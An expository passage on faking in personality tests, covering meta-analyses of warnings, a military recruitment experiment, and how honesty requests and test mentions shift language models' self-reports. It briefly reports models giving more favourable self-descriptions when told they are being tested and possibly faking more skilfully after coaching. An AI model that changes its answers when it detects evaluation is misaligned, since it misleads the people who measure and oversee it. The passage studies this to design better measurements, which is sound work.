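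A researcher could compare the probabilities under different instructions. Suppose a model rates a statement 5 with a probability of 0.20 when asked to be honest, 0.90 when told to impress and 0.55 with neither instruction. If the uninstructed answers are a mixture of the other two kinds, the share of faked ones is

(0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50

However, any probability between 0.20 and 0.90 would yield such a share, even if the model had only one way of answering and the three prompts shifted it by different amounts. The calculation also assumes that the model's answers to the honesty prompt are accurate, which the researcher would have to check against its behaviour.

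Some developers don't reveal these probabilities, but researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times in new conversations. With 100 repetitions, an estimated probability of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is precise enough for most purposes. For a model that reasons before answering, repetition also shows how the answer varies with the reasoning. Neither method can distinguish a motive to impress from an ordinary habit, since a model trained to describe itself favourably could give a 5 every time.

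### Do warnings work?

Many employers try to deter faking by warning applicants before or during the test. Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests*, pooled 34 studies and found that warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.39). They classified warnings by whether they addressed the ability, the opportunity or the motivation to fake. Warnings that addressed all three reduced faking the most, by 0.36 standard deviations, only slightly more than the overall average.

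Warnings were least effective in recruitment settings and among people who weren't university students, the conditions of most real hiring. The effects also varied so much between studies that Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some contexts.

An effect of 0.31 could therefore overstate what an employer would gain. *Using Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which warnings reduced faking by about 30 per cent, and by more if they mentioned consequences. According to Speer and colleagues, people told to fake on rating tests raise their scores on the traits that matter by about 0.99 standard deviations, so a 30 per cent reduction would be 0.30. Real applicants inflate their conscientiousness scores by about half a standard deviation. If warnings removed 30 per cent of that too, scores would fall by 0.15 standard deviations.

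### Why the consequence has to be believable

A threat of disqualification deters an applicant only if getting caught seems likely enough. Suppose a weak applicant has a 10 per cent chance of getting the job by answering honestly and a 20 per cent chance by faking without getting caught. If q is the probability of getting caught and disqualified, the chance of getting the job by faking is 0.20 × (1 − q). Honesty is the better choice only if

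q > 1 − 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50

Faking raises a strong applicant's chance only from 40 to 50 per cent, so q only has to exceed 0.20 to deter it. An applicant who thinks the employer catches one faker in three would therefore answer honestly if strong and fake if weak. The calculation leaves out conscience and embarrassment, but it suggests that a vague threat is least likely to deter weak applicants, because they have less to lose.

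Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*, compared different threats in an experiment with 466 trainees in the Canadian Armed Forces. Most of them imagined that they were applying to join, and saw one of four messages:

- The traditional warning said that recruiters would verify answers and that dishonesty could lead to disqualification.
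- The immediate-check warning added that the test contained items for detecting faking, with examples. It said recruiters could call the applicant's references, and that suspected fakers would have to defend each answer to an officer.
- The later-check warning said that officers would compare the answers with the applicant's behaviour during training, and that faking could lead to an unsuitable post.
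- The moral appeal asked trainees to imagine a deadly attack about which an intelligence officer had forgotten to pass on information. The officer had got the post by faking.

Only the immediate-check warning lowered conscientiousness scores. Trainees who saw it averaged 3.58 out of 5, compared with 3.80 for the traditional warning, 3.76 for the later check and 3.74 for the moral appeal. The difference from the traditional warning is about half a standard deviation. Scores for extraversion and emotional stability didn't differ significantly between the groups.

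The experiment can't show how much faking any of the warnings prevented, because no group imagined applying without a warning. The comparison group, which averaged 3.77, saw no warning, but it also didn't imagine applying, and the researchers asked its members to answer honestly. The trainees who saw the immediate-check warning scored even lower than those asked to be honest. They may have answered more accurately, or they may have understated their virtues for fear of having to defend them. The researchers also assigned the messages by class, so differences between classes could have affected the results.

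Still, the experiment supports the idea that a specific, immediate check deters people more than a distant one or an appeal to conscience. The retailer's warning also showed applicants that their answers were being checked, because it appeared only when every answer on the first page was extreme (NeoAcademic, *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings*, 2012).

Employers can make their threats only so credible, because the indices used to detect faking are so often wrong. An employer who claims to be able to identify fakers is exaggerating, and applicants may find out. Feeney and colleagues also note that warnings lose their effect when the same applicants see them repeatedly.

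Threats can also put off honest applicants. Lammers (2017), in *I Warned You! Applicant Reactions to Different Types of Warnings Against Faking*, found that applicants reacted better when a warning about invalid results also explained that honest answers help them find a suitable job. Combining the two messages deterred faking slightly more than either message alone.

A warning can also teach people to fake more carefully. Feeney and colleagues' immediate-check warning included sample items from an impression management scale, so an applicant could learn to admit to a few small faults and keep exaggerating elsewhere. When Robie and colleagues coached ChatGPT with similar information, it claimed to know fewer made-up things, which could mean that it was answering more honestly or faking better.

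### Asking a model to be honest

A language model has no career for a warning to threaten and no references to check. A warning might still change its answers, because the model computes them from text that includes the warning. A model playing an applicant could give more modest answers because a nervous applicant would. That would look like deterrence even if the model feared no consequences.

Researchers more often ask a model to answer honestly, which resembles the moral appeal that failed with the trainees. This may work better on models, because developers train them to follow instructions. But "answer this personality test honestly" also reveals that the model is taking a test. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, its answers became more favourable. Revealing the test could therefore counteract the request for honesty.

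A researcher can separate the two effects by testing the request for honesty and the mention of a test both separately and together. An agreeableness scale might give these invented averages:

| | No mention of a test | Prompt mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| No request for honesty | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Request for honesty | 3.7 | 4.2 |

In this example, asking for honesty lowers the score by 0.2 to 0.3 points, whether or not the prompt mentions a test. But a researcher who compared only the plain prompt (4.0) with the prompt that mentions a test and asks for honesty (4.2) would conclude that asking for honesty makes a model describe itself more favorably. Even the request alone isn't entirely neutral, since people seldom ask for honesty unless they have some reason to doubt it.

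The lowest score isn't necessarily the most accurate, either. If people who read the model's conversations rated its agreeableness at 4.0, the answer of 3.7 would be too low. A model asked to be honest may respond by sounding humble, just as the warned trainees may have understated their virtues.

A researcher could also give the model a believable warning that someone will compare its answers with its behaviour in 200 conversations, and then make the comparison. The warning would at least be true, and the comparison would show whether the warning had made the answers more accurate. But once the researcher has rated the conversations, those ratings are better evidence of the model's behaviour than its questionnaire answers.
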